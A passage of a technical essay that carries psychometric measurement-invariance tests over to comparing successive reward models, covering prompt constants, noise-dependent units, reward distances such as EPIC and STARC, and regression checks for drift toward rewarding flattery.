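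The indices can also disagree. *Personal Recovery in the General Population* compares people with and without a history of common mental disorders on a short recovery questionnaire. When the researchers constrained the thresholds to be equal across the two groups, the CFI fell by 0.011, just over the limit, while the RMSEA improved by 0.013. The RMSEA formula divides by the degrees of freedom, which increase with each added constraint, so the RMSEA can improve when the constraints barely worsen the fit. The researchers accepted scalar invariance, which was reasonable, but someone who wanted to reject it could have cited the CFI from the same analysis.

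### What researchers do when a step fails

When some items fail the test, researchers most often turn to partial invariance, letting those items' loadings or intercepts differ between the two times while keeping the rest equal. They usually find the items with modification indices, which estimate how much chi-square would fall if they removed one constraint. In the anxiety survey, letting the sleep item's intercept differ restores the fit, and the estimated change in anxiety becomes 0, the correct value.

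By convention, at least two items must keep equal loadings and intercepts at both times. Leitgöb and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether two are enough. A few studies found that they were not, while detailed simulations in 2019 found that they were under various conditions. In the anxiety example, the data would fit equally well if anxiety had risen by a full unit, nothing else had affected the sleep item, and the intercepts for tension and worry had fallen by 1.0 and 0.8. Most people would reject that account because it needs two items to shift by just the right amounts. The convention relies on the same preference for simpler accounts, which is an assumption about how scales change that the answers don't test.

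The alignment method, which Tihomir Asparouhov and Bengt Muthén introduced in 2014, makes the same assumption explicit. It starts from the configural model and looks for the construct means and variances that minimise non-invariance, using a measure that favours a few large differences over many small ones. One such measure adds the square roots of the differences, whereas the more familiar sum of squares favours many small differences.

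| Assumed rise in anxiety | Unexplained change in tension, worry and sleep | Sum of square roots | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| 0.18 | −0.18, −0.14, 0.49 | 1.51 | 0.30 |
| 1 | −1.00, −0.80, 0 | 1.89 | 1.64 |

For the same answers, the sum of square roots is lowest when anxiety hasn't changed, and the sum of squares is lowest when anxiety has risen by 0.18. *What to do when scalar invariance fails* (2016) recommends an extended form of alignment for comparisons across many countries, where full scalar invariance usually fails.

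Approximate invariance allows the loadings and intercepts of all items at once to differ slightly between the two times. Researchers fit a Bayesian model with a prior that each difference is close to zero. A typical prior has a variance of 0.01, which puts 95% of differences within about 0.2 of zero. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, the method works best when there are many small differences that cancel out. A single large shift, such as the sleep item's 0.6, is six standard deviations from zero under that prior. The model would pull it towards the other items and distort their estimates too. Simulations haven't settled which variance to use, and Leitgöb and colleagues accept that at some point researchers must conclude that invariance doesn't hold.

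### How often do scales pass?

*Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting* (Putnick and Bornstein, 2016) reviewed 126 articles containing 269 invariance tests. Most of the tests covered the configural, metric and scalar steps, and fewer also covered the error variances. About a third reported partial invariance. A scale's level of invariance was generally unrelated to the sample size, the number of groups or the size of the model, but tests that reported indices such as the CFI reached higher levels. These indices may be more lenient than chi-square, or researchers may turn to them after a chi-square test has rejected invariance.

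Published tests probably overstate how often invariance holds, because researchers choose when to run and report them. Maassen, D'Urso and colleagues (2025) avoided part of this problem in *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* by running tests themselves. They searched 426 psychology articles with open data and found 929 comparisons of scale scores in 96 of them. The original researchers had tested invariance for only 4% of the comparisons, and Maassen and colleagues could not reproduce any of those tests. Of the 174 new tests they ran, only 26% reached scalar invariance and 58% failed completely. In nearly half the cases where the configural model failed, the number of factors seemed to differ between the groups.

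Some scales may pass because researchers are lenient at the first step. Hayduk (2016), in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, argues that researchers routinely accept configural models that the data clearly contradict. The main example is a 2012 analysis of twelve survey questions about work, answered by 645 people in Great Britain and 820 in the United States. The configural model grouped the questions under three constructs and had a chi-square of 399.6 on 102 degrees of freedom. A correct model would give a value near 102, with a standard deviation of about 14, so this result was about 20 standard deviations too high. The analysts called the fit acceptable, but then treated chi-square increases of 10 to 20 at the later steps as evidence against invariance.

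Hayduk reanalysed the survey and added the respondents' sex and age. If the three work constructs were the real sources of the answers, sex and age should relate to the twelve questions only through those constructs, but they did not. Chi-square rose from 448.4 in Hayduk's version of the original model to 680.2, with 36 more degrees of freedom. Equal loadings in such a model would show only that the model is wrong about both countries in the same way.

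Defenders of fit indices can correctly reply that chi-square will reject any simple model of human answers if the sample is large enough, because no such model is exactly true. But a high CFI still isn't reassuring. Hayduk points out that a model with one construct can sometimes fit perfectly when three constructs produced the data. The size of the misfit is therefore a poor guide to how wrong the model is, and a check against outside variables, like the one with sex and age, is more informative than another index.

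### Is invariance necessary for a valid comparison?

Most textbooks treat scalar invariance as a condition for comparing means. Political scientists who compare values across countries have challenged this, partly because their scales often fail the test. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Invariance*, argue that much of the failure is an arithmetic consequence of survey scales having a top and a bottom. When nearly everyone in a country answers near one end, the items have little variation to share. A yes-or-no question has a variance of 0.25 if half the respondents agree and 0.0475 if 95% do. Correlations and loadings then tend to differ between countries even if everyone understands the questions the same way. Welzel and colleagues would judge a scale by whether its scores relate to other variables as theory predicts.

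Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, make three objections. First, Welzel and colleagues treat values as formative constructs, made up of their items, without enough theoretical support. Second, factor models for ordered categories already exist for items with averages near the end of the scale. Third, the proposed check of correlating national scores with another variable is circular, because the correlation is informative only if the scores are comparable. In *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, Fischer and colleagues support the third objection with simulations and earlier research on intelligence and response styles. They find that a biased scale can still show the correlations that theory predicts.

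Welzel and colleagues responded in *Against the Mainstream* with a mathematical proof that differences in group means on closed scales produce non-invariance. The proof supports their claim that a failed test doesn't show that groups understand the items differently, but it doesn't show that the means are comparable. Meuleman and colleagues have the better argument on comparability, because an item whose scores are already at the top of its scale will understate a further rise in the construct, whatever the reason for the failed test.

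Some psychometricians reject the requirement of invariance altogether. They argue that nobody observes the "true" change in a construct, so any estimate depends on a rule for averaging over items that indicate different amounts of change. Full invariance makes the choice of rule irrelevant, but it is rare. Without it, the sum of square roots and the sum of squares give different answers, and with only a few items the data can't show which is right. Partial invariance has another drawback when there are three or more waves, because the first two may be compared on different items from the last two. These critics would often keep every item and report the variation between items as uncertainty. In the anxiety survey, the three items changed by 0, 0 and 0.6. If they are a sample of the questions that could have been asked, the average change of 0.2 has a standard error of 0.2, so the survey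 gives little reason to believe that anxiety rose.

Other critics question whether the standard suits the purpose. *The mismeasure of culture* traces invariance testing to concerns about fairness in high-stakes testing of individuals, and proposes a different method for comparing cultures. Funder and Gardiner (2024) also question the premises of the requirement. *Benefits of a pragmatic approach* cites them for the point that factor scores, the usual remedy, are awkward for showing trends over time because their scale differs from one data set to the next. It compares factor scores with simple composite scores for each country.

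The critics are most persuasive about dropping items. If the building work kept the students awake, the sleep item's shift doesn't reflect a change in anxiety, and freeing its intercept gives the right estimate. But if there was no building work, and anxiety before the summer exams mainly takes the form of lying awake, the shift is part of what the survey was meant to detect, and freeing the intercept would remove it from the estimate. The students' answers could be identical in both cases. *A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables* (2024) makes the general point that the standard tests don't show why invariance fails. To choose between the two explanations, researchers would have to ask the students what kept them awake, or compare them with students in a quieter building.

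## Which differences between two reward models carry no information?

Two reward models can score the same response very differently and still predict the same probability that people will prefer it to any other response to the same prompt. Preference data don't determine the level of the scores for a prompt, and they determine the unit only relative to the noise in annotators' choices. So a difference in level or unit between rounds is not evidence of construct drift.

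### A separate constant for every prompt

Let r(x, y) be the reward for response y to prompt x. Suppose a second reward model adds c(x), an amount that depends on the prompt but not on the response:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there the added amount cancels:

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = [r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

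The two models predict the same probability for every pair and have the same training loss, so no number of comparisons can distinguish them. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call such reward functions equivalent and show that they have the same optimal policy when training includes the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

Preference data leave one constant undetermined for each prompt. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), the Bradley–Terry model determines strengths only if a chain of comparisons connects all the items, and even then it needs one extra constraint to fix their level. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so no chain connects responses to different prompts, and each prompt needs its own constraint.

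In the invented example below, two retrained models, P and Q, score the same six responses as the original model. P's scores are 3 higher than the original's for every sky response and 1 lower for every poem. Q's are 2 higher for every sky response and 2 lower for every poem.

| Response | Original | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky, best | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Sky, middle | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Sky, worst | 0 | 3 | 2 |
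| Poem, best | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Poem, middle | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Poem, worst | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Average | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

All three models predict the same preferences. But if a developer ran the scalar step of the invariance sequence on these raw scores, P would fail because its intercept is one point higher. Q would pass only because its two shifts cancel. With three times as many sky responses as poems, Q's average would also be one point above the original's, and Q would fail too. A model can also pass despite construct drift, for example if a new reward for length raises scores by 0.3 on average and the prompt constants happen to lower them by 0.3.

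The constants can also disturb the metric step, because they add variation between prompts that is unrelated to preferences. The original model's raw scores correlate only 0.76 with Q's, although the two models agree perfectly within each prompt.

### Do the levels mean anything in practice?

A reward model scores all prompts with one network rather than storing a separate constant for each, so what it learns from one prompt affects its scores for others. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that items or features can be meaningfully compared when similar training comparisons connect them. For example, a network that has learned from many prompts that vague explanations lose may give low scores to every response to a hard prompt if all of those responses are vague.

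Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested whether these levels are useful. They used six reward models to score 1,512 responses to 378 prompts from HelpSteer, which has human helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. When they kept the 30% of responses with the highest scores, the average rating was 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the reward model, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from each score the average score of twelve other responses to the same prompt, which removes the prompt's constant, and selected again. The average rating fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. It fell by at least 0.15 for the three models trained only on pairwise preferences, so their levels contained information about quality even though the training loss did not require it.

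The information in a reward model's levels may not carry over to the next round, because the loss doesn't depend on the levels and retraining can change them without making the model any worse at predicting choices. A developer who wants dependable levels has to train for them with ratings of individual responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise matched reward models with and without each prompt's average rating as a target. In the larger size, the target raised the average rating of the selected responses by 0.118 points, although accuracy within prompts was slightly lower (75.3% versus 76.1%). Accuracy on pairs, the usual measure of a reward model, therefore doesn't show whether its levels are comparable.

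### The unit of reward depends on label noise

A more general form of the Bradley-Terry model includes the amount of noise in annotators' choices, τ:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)) / τ)]

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, derive this form by assuming that annotators add a random error to the value of each response and choose the higher total. They set τ to 1 for simplicity, as is conventional. The data can't determine τ separately from the scale of the rewards, because doubling both the rewards and the noise leaves every probability unchanged. With τ set to 1, rewards are in units of annotator noise, and the difference between two responses' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that annotators prefer the first to the second.

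| Share of annotators who prefer A | Reward gap |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 |
| 75% | 1.1 |
| 90% | 2.2 |
| 99% | 4.6 |

Suppose 90% of first-round annotators prefer A to B, and the second-round annotators have the same standards but work in a hurry, which doubles the noise. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calculates that the share preferring A then falls to 75%. The reward gap between A and B will shrink from 2.2 in the old model to 1.1 in the new one, and all other gaps will halve too. More consistent annotators would widen the gaps, as would an AI judge that nearly always gives the same verdict on the same pair.

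Disagreement between annotators also shrinks the gaps. A 75% majority could mean that every annotator finds A slightly better, or that three quarters of them firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. The fitted gap is 1.1 in both cases. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the standard model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap.

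Gaps also shrink when annotators compare responses that are closer in quality, as they may in later rounds. If the noise stays the same, the smaller gaps are accurate and the unit hasn't changed. But annotators may pay less attention to subtle differences, which makes their choices noisier. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that, without further assumptions, annotators' choices can't be used to separate the reward from their attention or default habits, such as favouring familiar formats.

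This makes it risky to standardise each round's scores by their own spread. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) divides reward gaps by the standard deviation of the rewards to remove arbitrary differences in scale, which is reasonable when all the models score the same responses. If each round's model scores only its own policy's responses, the division also removes any real change in how much those responses vary in quality.

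The training procedure affects the unit even if the labels don't change. Many pairs have only one label, so the observed agreement on them is 100%, which corresponds to an infinite reward gap. Training can keep reducing the loss on such a pair by widening the gap, for example from 0.20 at a gap of 1.5 to 0.05 at a gap of 3. Longer training therefore tends to stretch the scale, although conflicting labels on similar pairs limit this.

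Regularisation, which penalises large weights or scores, shrinks the scale. For one pair with one label, a penalty of 0.05 times the squared gap gives a best-fitting gap of 1.6. Making the penalty ten times weaker increases the gap to 3.4 and the predicted probability from 84% to 97%, though the only evidence in both cases is that one person preferred A.

Noise can also differ between topics, for instance if annotators agree more about arithmetic than about poetry. Then no single factor converts one round's scores to the other's. Fang and colleagues let the noise vary by giving each response both an average reward and a standard deviation, and they prove that comparisons alone can't determine the scale of either. To fix the scale, they also ask whether each response is above a low bar and whether it is above a high one. If the bars are at 0 and 1, and a response has an 84% chance of clearing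 the first and a 50% chance of clearing the second, then on a normal curve its average and standard deviation must both be 1. In their experiments, an external reward model or AI judges supplied these labels, so the scale stays the same across rounds only if the judge's standards do.

### What stays the same

A constant for each prompt leaves every difference within that prompt unchanged. A change of unit multiplies all differences by the same positive number.

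| Quantity | Unaffected by prompt constants | Unaffected by a change of unit |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | No | No |
| Order of responses to different prompts | No | Yes |
| Difference between two responses to one prompt | Yes | No |
| Order of responses to one prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Ratio of two differences within prompts | Yes | Yes |
| Ratio of loadings within prompts | Yes | Yes |

The ratio of loadings is the most useful of these for detecting construct drift. Suppose that, among responses to the same prompt, a reward score rises by 1.5 for each unit of correctness and 0.5 for each unit of brevity. If the loadings double to 3.0 and 1.0 after retraining, metric invariance fails, but correctness still counts three times as much as brevity, so a change of unit could explain the difference. If they become 3.0 and 2.0, correctness counts only 1.5 times as much as brevity, which no change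 of unit can explain.

*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) uses the same idea to recover the relative weights of several rewards from choices. It requires the weights to add up to one, so 1.5 and 0.5 become 0.75 and 0.25, as do 3.0 and 1.0. This works only if the attributes vary separately in the training pairs. If the more correct response is always the shorter one, we can't tell from the choices which attribute mattered. Loadings from separate heads are harder to compare because each head may have its own unit.

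Even the order of responses within a prompt varies by chance. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained reward models with the same configuration, the models disagreed with each other about the order of 15% to 19% of response pairs. A reversal rate in that range between rounds needn't mean that the new model measures something different.

The order can also depend on which pairs annotators saw. Dong and colleagues give an example in which two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, because the three reward gaps would each have to be 0.69, but the gaps around any cycle must add up to zero. If the first round collects only the comparisons A–B and B–C, and the second only B–C and C–A, the first reward model will rank A above B and the second will rank B above A, even though no annotator has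 changed their mind.

### What preference data can identify

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat these ambiguities as cases of a general problem. They ask which reward functions would produce exactly the same data, even in unlimited amounts. The ambiguity matters only if reward functions that fit the data give different answers to the developer's question. Comparisons within prompts can therefore be enough to choose the best response to each prompt, but not the best responses across prompts.

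The theorems concern tasks with many steps, where a person compares two complete episodes. If people make errors exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, unlimited comparisons determine the total reward of every possible episode up to one shared constant. If people never make errors, the scale is also undetermined, because their choices show only which episode is better. Noisy choices are more informative because the error rate also shows how far apart the two episodes are.

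The result for noisy choices assumes an exact form of noise and unlimited data, and Skalse and colleagues expect real data to violate both assumptions. The result also assumes that people can compare episodes with different starting points. Annotators of language models normally compare responses to the same prompt, which is why each prompt has its own constant.

### Centring on a reference response

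A developer can remove a prompt's constant by subtracting the score of a fixed reference response, y₀:

r(x, y) − r(x, y₀)

If the middle response to each prompt in the earlier table is the reference, all three models give the responses centred scores of 1, 0 and −1. The centred score measures how much better a response is than the reference, still in units of label noise.

The reference responses must be the same in every round. If each round's policy supplied its own, the average centred score would stay close to zero however much the policy improved. Drift can also change the reference's score. In the earlier example where the second reward model adds 0.05 for every word above 30, a 50-word reference gains a point. The centred score of a 30-word response then falls by a point although its raw score hasn't changed. Averaging over several references makes the result less dependent on any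 one of them, but the choice still matters. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that the effect of centring changed with the language model that wrote the references.

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) corrects scores differently, by replacing each one with the share of reference responses that it beats. A response that beats nine of twelve references scores 0.75. Since this share depends only on the order of the scores, it removes prompt constants, changes of unit and any other distortion that preserves the order. It also discards the size of the gaps between scores, and once the policy's responses beat every reference, further improvement cannot raise their scores.

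### Distances that ignore harmless differences

Researchers in reinforcement learning have developed distances between reward functions that ignore transformations known to be harmless. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the first, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It applies to tasks where an agent in state s takes action a and moves to state s′. In such tasks, a designer can add a bonus for entering a state and take it back when the agent leaves, without changing which policies are best. This is called potential shaping. EPIC first converts each reward function R to a standard form that cancels any shaping:

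C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here γ is the discount on future rewards, E is an average, and the capital letters are randomly drawn states and actions. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised functions over a chosen set of transitions and converts it to a distance:

D = √[(1 − ρ) / 2]

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Changing the unit has no effect because it doesn't alter the correlation. For a reward model that scores each response once, the equivalent step is to subtract each prompt's average score before computing the correlation. In the earlier table, the distance between the original model and Q is 0.35 on the raw scores and 0 after this subtraction. The maximum mean discrepancy, which Wolf and colleagues use, instead compares distributions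 of scores.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits the loss from optimising the wrong reward function. If πA and πB are the best policies under rewards RA and RB, and G is the total reward measured by RA, then

G(πA) − G(πB) ≤ 16K‖RA‖D / (1 − γ)

where ‖RA‖ is a measure of the size of the rewards. K depends on how well the comparison data cover what the two optimised policies do. If a policy makes some transition 1% of the time and that transition makes up 0.001% of the comparison data, K must be at least 1,000, and the bound is probably too loose to be useful. If the transition is missing from the data, there is no bound at all. For successive reward models, a small distance on old responses therefore guarantees little about the responses that a newly optimised policy will write.

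Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, point out that EPIC's broad coverage includes transitions that can't happen, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. The training data contains nothing like these transitions, so a learned reward function's scores on them are arbitrary and can dominate the distance. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) uses a model of the environment to keep the comparison close to realistic transitions. DARD predicted the performance of trained policies better than EPIC did in two simulated physical environments, but they didn't prove a bound on the loss.

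*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduces Standardised Reward Comparison, a family of distances with stronger guarantees. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. It also gives an upper and a lower limit on the worst-case loss, as a share of the range of reward available. EPIC has no such lower limit, and can be above zero for two functions that rank all policies identically. In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD, and 0.86 for a comparable STARC distance.

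Distances estimated from samples can still mislead. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated STARC distance between a reward function and a reshaped copy of it was 0.90, although the true distance was 0. A random reward function scored 1.38 and the exact opposite of the original scored 1.71, so the estimates ranked the three correctly despite having the wrong values. Before setting a maximum acceptable distance between rounds, a developer would need to know what estimated distance two equivalent models produce.

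None of these distances shows whether either reward model is right. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping reward models by distance, on the grounds that a result reached by several methods is more likely to be correct. That reasoning is weaker for successive reward models, whose errors are probably related.

### Why some training methods ignore shift and scale

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, samples several responses to each prompt and standardises their rewards within that group:

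advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

The policy becomes more likely to write responses with a positive advantage and less likely to write those with a negative one. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) notes that adding a constant to every reward in the group changes the mean but not the centred rewards or the standard deviation. Multiplying the rewards by a positive constant also has almost no effect. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 have the same advantages as scores of 4, 3 and 2 or 8, 6 and 4, namely 1.22, 0 and −1.22. A retrained reward model that differs from the old one only by a constant for each prompt and a change of unit would therefore produce practically the same update.

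The update does respond to construct drift. If the new model rewards length, longer responses in the group get higher advantages. Standardisation can also magnify trivial differences, since scores of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 produce nearly the same advantages as scores of 2, 1 and 0.

The unit of reward still matters for methods that don't divide by the standard deviation. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the best policy multiplies the starting policy's odds between two responses by exp(gap/β), where gap is the difference in their rewards and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 1 and the starting policy writes two responses equally often. A gap of 1.1 makes the better one about three times as likely as the other, and a gap of 2.2 makes it about nine times as likely. Stretching the scale therefore has the same effect as weakening the penalty, and can cause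 overoptimisation sooner.

GRPO solves the earlier problem of combining rewards with different spreads only if the developer standardises each reward separately before adding them. It also doesn't keep a fixed cut-off on the raw scores valid when the reward model is retrained. Developers can't use the standardised rewards to report progress either, because they average zero in every group and every round, whatever the quality of the responses.

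## How would the invariance tests run on two successive reward models?

A developer can test two successive reward models by having both score the same responses and checking whether quality, and features such as flattery, affect both models' scores in the same way. The developer also needs to know how much two reward models differ when only the random choices in training have changed. The full procedure is a proposal, but researchers have already used most of its parts on individual reward models and on language models that act as judges.

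### Scoring the same responses

The developer might start with 500 prompts that neither reward model saw in training and collect four responses to each from the first-round policy and four from the second. Both reward models then score all 4,000 responses. The sample includes first-round responses because otherwise it would mostly test the old reward model on text unlike its training data. It also needs second-round responses to show how the new reward model scores the kind of text it will be used on.

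Because the responses are fixed, any difference between the two sets of scores comes from the reward models. Before comparing the scores, the developer subtracts each model's average score for each prompt, because preference data don't determine that average. Responses to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so standard errors should treat the 500 prompts, not the 4,000 responses, as the independent units.

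### Reward models with several indicators

In this example, each reward model has five heads, which score correctness, completeness, clarity, agreement with the user and praise of the user. The analysis treats each response as a case, each head's score as an indicator, and the two reward models as two waves of measurement. The developer fits the configural, metric and scalar models in turn, and lets each head's errors correlate across rounds because the two reward models may share a base network. The invented figures below show one possible failure at each step.

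| Step that fails | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Agreement and praise correlate 0.25 with each other and 0.40 with correctness | They correlate 0.60 with each other and 0.05 with correctness |
| Metric | Agreement has a loading of 0.5 | Agreement has a loading of 1.0 |
| Scalar | Agreement has an intercept of 0 | Agreement has an intercept of 0.4 |

In the configural case, agreement with the user has become part of a separate factor. Under the old model, one factor with loadings of 0.8 for correctness and 0.5 for both agreement and praise reproduces the correlations, since 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Under the new model, a correlation of 0.05 with correctness would require loadings of about 0.06 for agreement and praise. The two would then correlate at about 0.004, far below the observed 0.60. The developer needs at least two indicators of flattery to detect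 the separate factor. With agreement alone, the change would appear only as a drop in its loading towards zero.

In the metric case, the agreement score rises twice as fast with helpfulness as it did before. The head's unit may have doubled, so the developer should also check the correlations. If the unit doubled, the errors would double too, and the correlation between agreement and correctness would stay at 0.40. If the loading doubled but the errors stayed the same size, the correlation would rise to about 0.60.

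Subtracting each prompt's average would make the test of scalar invariance pass automatically, because it sets the mean of every indicator to zero for both models. The developer can instead subtract the average score of the old policy's responses to each prompt and examine the new policy's responses. An intercept that rises from 0 to 0.4 then means that the new reward model gives the new policy's responses 0.4 more for agreement than it gives equally helpful responses from the old policy. This method can't detect an equal rise in every response's agreement score, but such a rise doesn't affect the choice between responses to the same prompt.

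A developer who applies a fixed cut-off to raw scores needs to test their level. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, compared 33 configurations of language-model judges with workers who rated AI responses to tasks from their own occupations. Twenty-five configurations agreed with the workers on at least 60% of response pairs, counting ties as half. But the configurations' estimates of the share of acceptable responses ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, compared with 61.1% for the workers. Scores with nearly the right average can still give the wrong acceptance rate. One judge's mean was only 0.12 points above the workers' on a nine-point scale, but its acceptance rate was 17.3 percentage points higher because its scores clustered near the cut-off.

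Because the stored responses don't change between rounds, they also allow a test that repeated surveys of people don't. If both reward models measure the same attribute of the responses, the factors behind the old and new scores should correlate perfectly. A correlation of 0.8 between students' anxiety in September and in May would be unremarkable, since the students themselves may have changed. With stored responses, it would mean that 36% of the variance in the new factor is unrelated to the old one, even if every loading and intercept had stayed the same. Chance differences in training will also push the correlation below 1, so the developer should compare it with the correlation between two models trained on the same data.

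Researchers have applied the standard steps to language-model outputs, though mostly to simulated survey respondents. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) compared simulated men with simulated women. The comparative fit index (CFI) was 0.954 at the configural step, 0.953 at the metric step and 0.932 at the scalar step, where the drop was about twice the usual limit of 0.01. Chi-square rose by 37 at the metric step and by 273 at the scalar step, with 19 added constraints each time, and both increases were statistically significant. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared people's answers to a personality questionnaire with those of language models imitating them. The questions grouped the same way in many conditions, but in one the openness questions split into two clusters, which is a configural failure.

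### Item response models for judges

If the indicators are marks in ordered categories, the developer can use an item response model. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, did this with seven language-model judges and the graded response model:

P(mark ≥ k) = 1 / [1 + exp(−a(θ − bₖ))]

Here θ is the quality of the text, a is how sharply the judge's marks separate good texts from bad ones, and bₖ is the quality at which the judge has an even chance of giving a mark of k or higher. Choi and colleagues gave each judge its original instructions and three trivially altered versions, with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. Each version had its own a and bₖ, but all four shared one θ for each text, so the model could separate the effect of the wording from differences in quality.

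One study tested seven judges against two conditions. A judge's behaviour had to vary little across versions, and at least 70% of the variance in estimated quality had to reflect real differences between texts. No judge met both conditions on every criterion. On responses from HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, GPT-4o met both for helpfulness, but none of the seven judges reached 70% for coherence. A developer should check both conditions before testing invariance, because a noisy indicator can appear to change between rounds when it has not.

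Choi and colleagues then compared the judges' quality estimates with human marks. In a text task they plotted, every judge's estimates rose with the human marks, though at different rates, and they concluded that judges and people measured the same construct on different scales. In an image task, some estimates levelled off or fell as human marks rose, which they took as a sign that the judges assessed something else. The image result is more informative, because a judge that rewarded length would also produce rising estimates if better texts tended to be longer. The correlations with human marks on the text tasks were also only 0.2 to 0.5.

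To compare successive reward models, the developer would use the two models in place of the versions of the instructions and sort their rewards into ordered bands. Changes in a and bₖ correspond to changes in the loading and intercept, respectively. Two reward scores aren't enough to estimate θ reliably, so the analysis would also need human ratings or further indicators.

### Reward models with a single score

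Most reward models give only one score, and for these a regression is simpler. People rate each response once for quality and once for a feature that might distort the reward, such as flattery. The developer then fits the same equation to each model's scores:

reward = prompt constant + w × quality + v × flattery + error

This is a test for differential item functioning. If v has changed, the gap in expected reward between two responses of equal quality that differ in flattery will change from one round to the next.

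In an invented example, one reply answers the user directly. The other opens with a compliment on the user's insight, which counts as one unit of flattery. The flattering reply is also 0.2 units worse in quality.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on quality | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Weight on flattery | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Flattering reply's reward minus plain reply's | −0.070 | +0.126 |
| Predicted share preferring the flattering reply | 48% | 53% |
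| Loss of quality that one unit of flattery offsets | 0.08 | 0.40 |

The new model's margin is 0.62 × (−0.2) + 0.25 = 0.126. The predicted preference moves by only five percentage points, but a developer who keeps the higher-scoring reply will now keep the worse one. The weight on quality has hardly changed, so a test on pairs that differ only in quality would show almost no difference between the models. A change of unit can't explain the result, because the ratio of the two weights has changed.

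Errors in the human ratings can distort the estimated weight on flattery. For example, if better replies also tend to be more flattering, the regression will attribute some of the quality that raters miss to flattery. The distortion equals w × k, where w is the model's weight on quality and k depends only on the responses and their ratings. Because the developer uses the same ratings for both models, the error in the change is only (0.62 − 0.60) × k. If k is 0.3, each model's estimated weight on flattery is off by about 0.18, but the difference between them is off by only 0.006. The regression can therefore measure a change in the weight on flattery much more accurately than the weight itself, provided that the weight on quality is stable.

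Omitted features are a greater problem. If flattering replies also tend to be longer and the new model has started to reward length, the estimated weight on flattery will rise unless the regression includes length. Flattery may also help poor replies more than good ones, which the developer can check by adding the product of quality and flattery to the regression.

### A published before-and-after comparison

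In *SEAL*, the closest published example, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied two reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. The later model's training data included 160,800 pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness that were not in the earlier model's. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the texts for 19 features, and the researchers regressed each model's rewards on those labels with a separate constant for each prompt.

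The earlier model scored harmless texts 0.85 points lower than otherwise similar harmful ones, and the later model scored them 2.09 points higher. The effect of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Because the effect of harmlessness changed sign, a different scoring unit can't explain the results. The later model also agreed with human choices on 74% of the pairs, up from 57%, although on 8% of all pairs it was wrong where the earlier model had been right. The change in what the model rewards was mostly deliberate, since the added data were meant to teach harmlessness.

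The comparison has weaknesses as a test of invariance. Revel and colleagues compared only one model from each stage, so they couldn't tell how much of the smaller changes was due to chance in training. They also found that some labels changed when a different language model did the labelling. In 73% of pairs, the helpfulness and harmlessness labels favoured neither response. In a regression with a constant for each prompt, a pair adds nothing directly to the estimate for a feature if both responses have the same label for it, so the harmlessness result rests on far fewer comparisons than the size of the dataset suggests.

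### Testing many features

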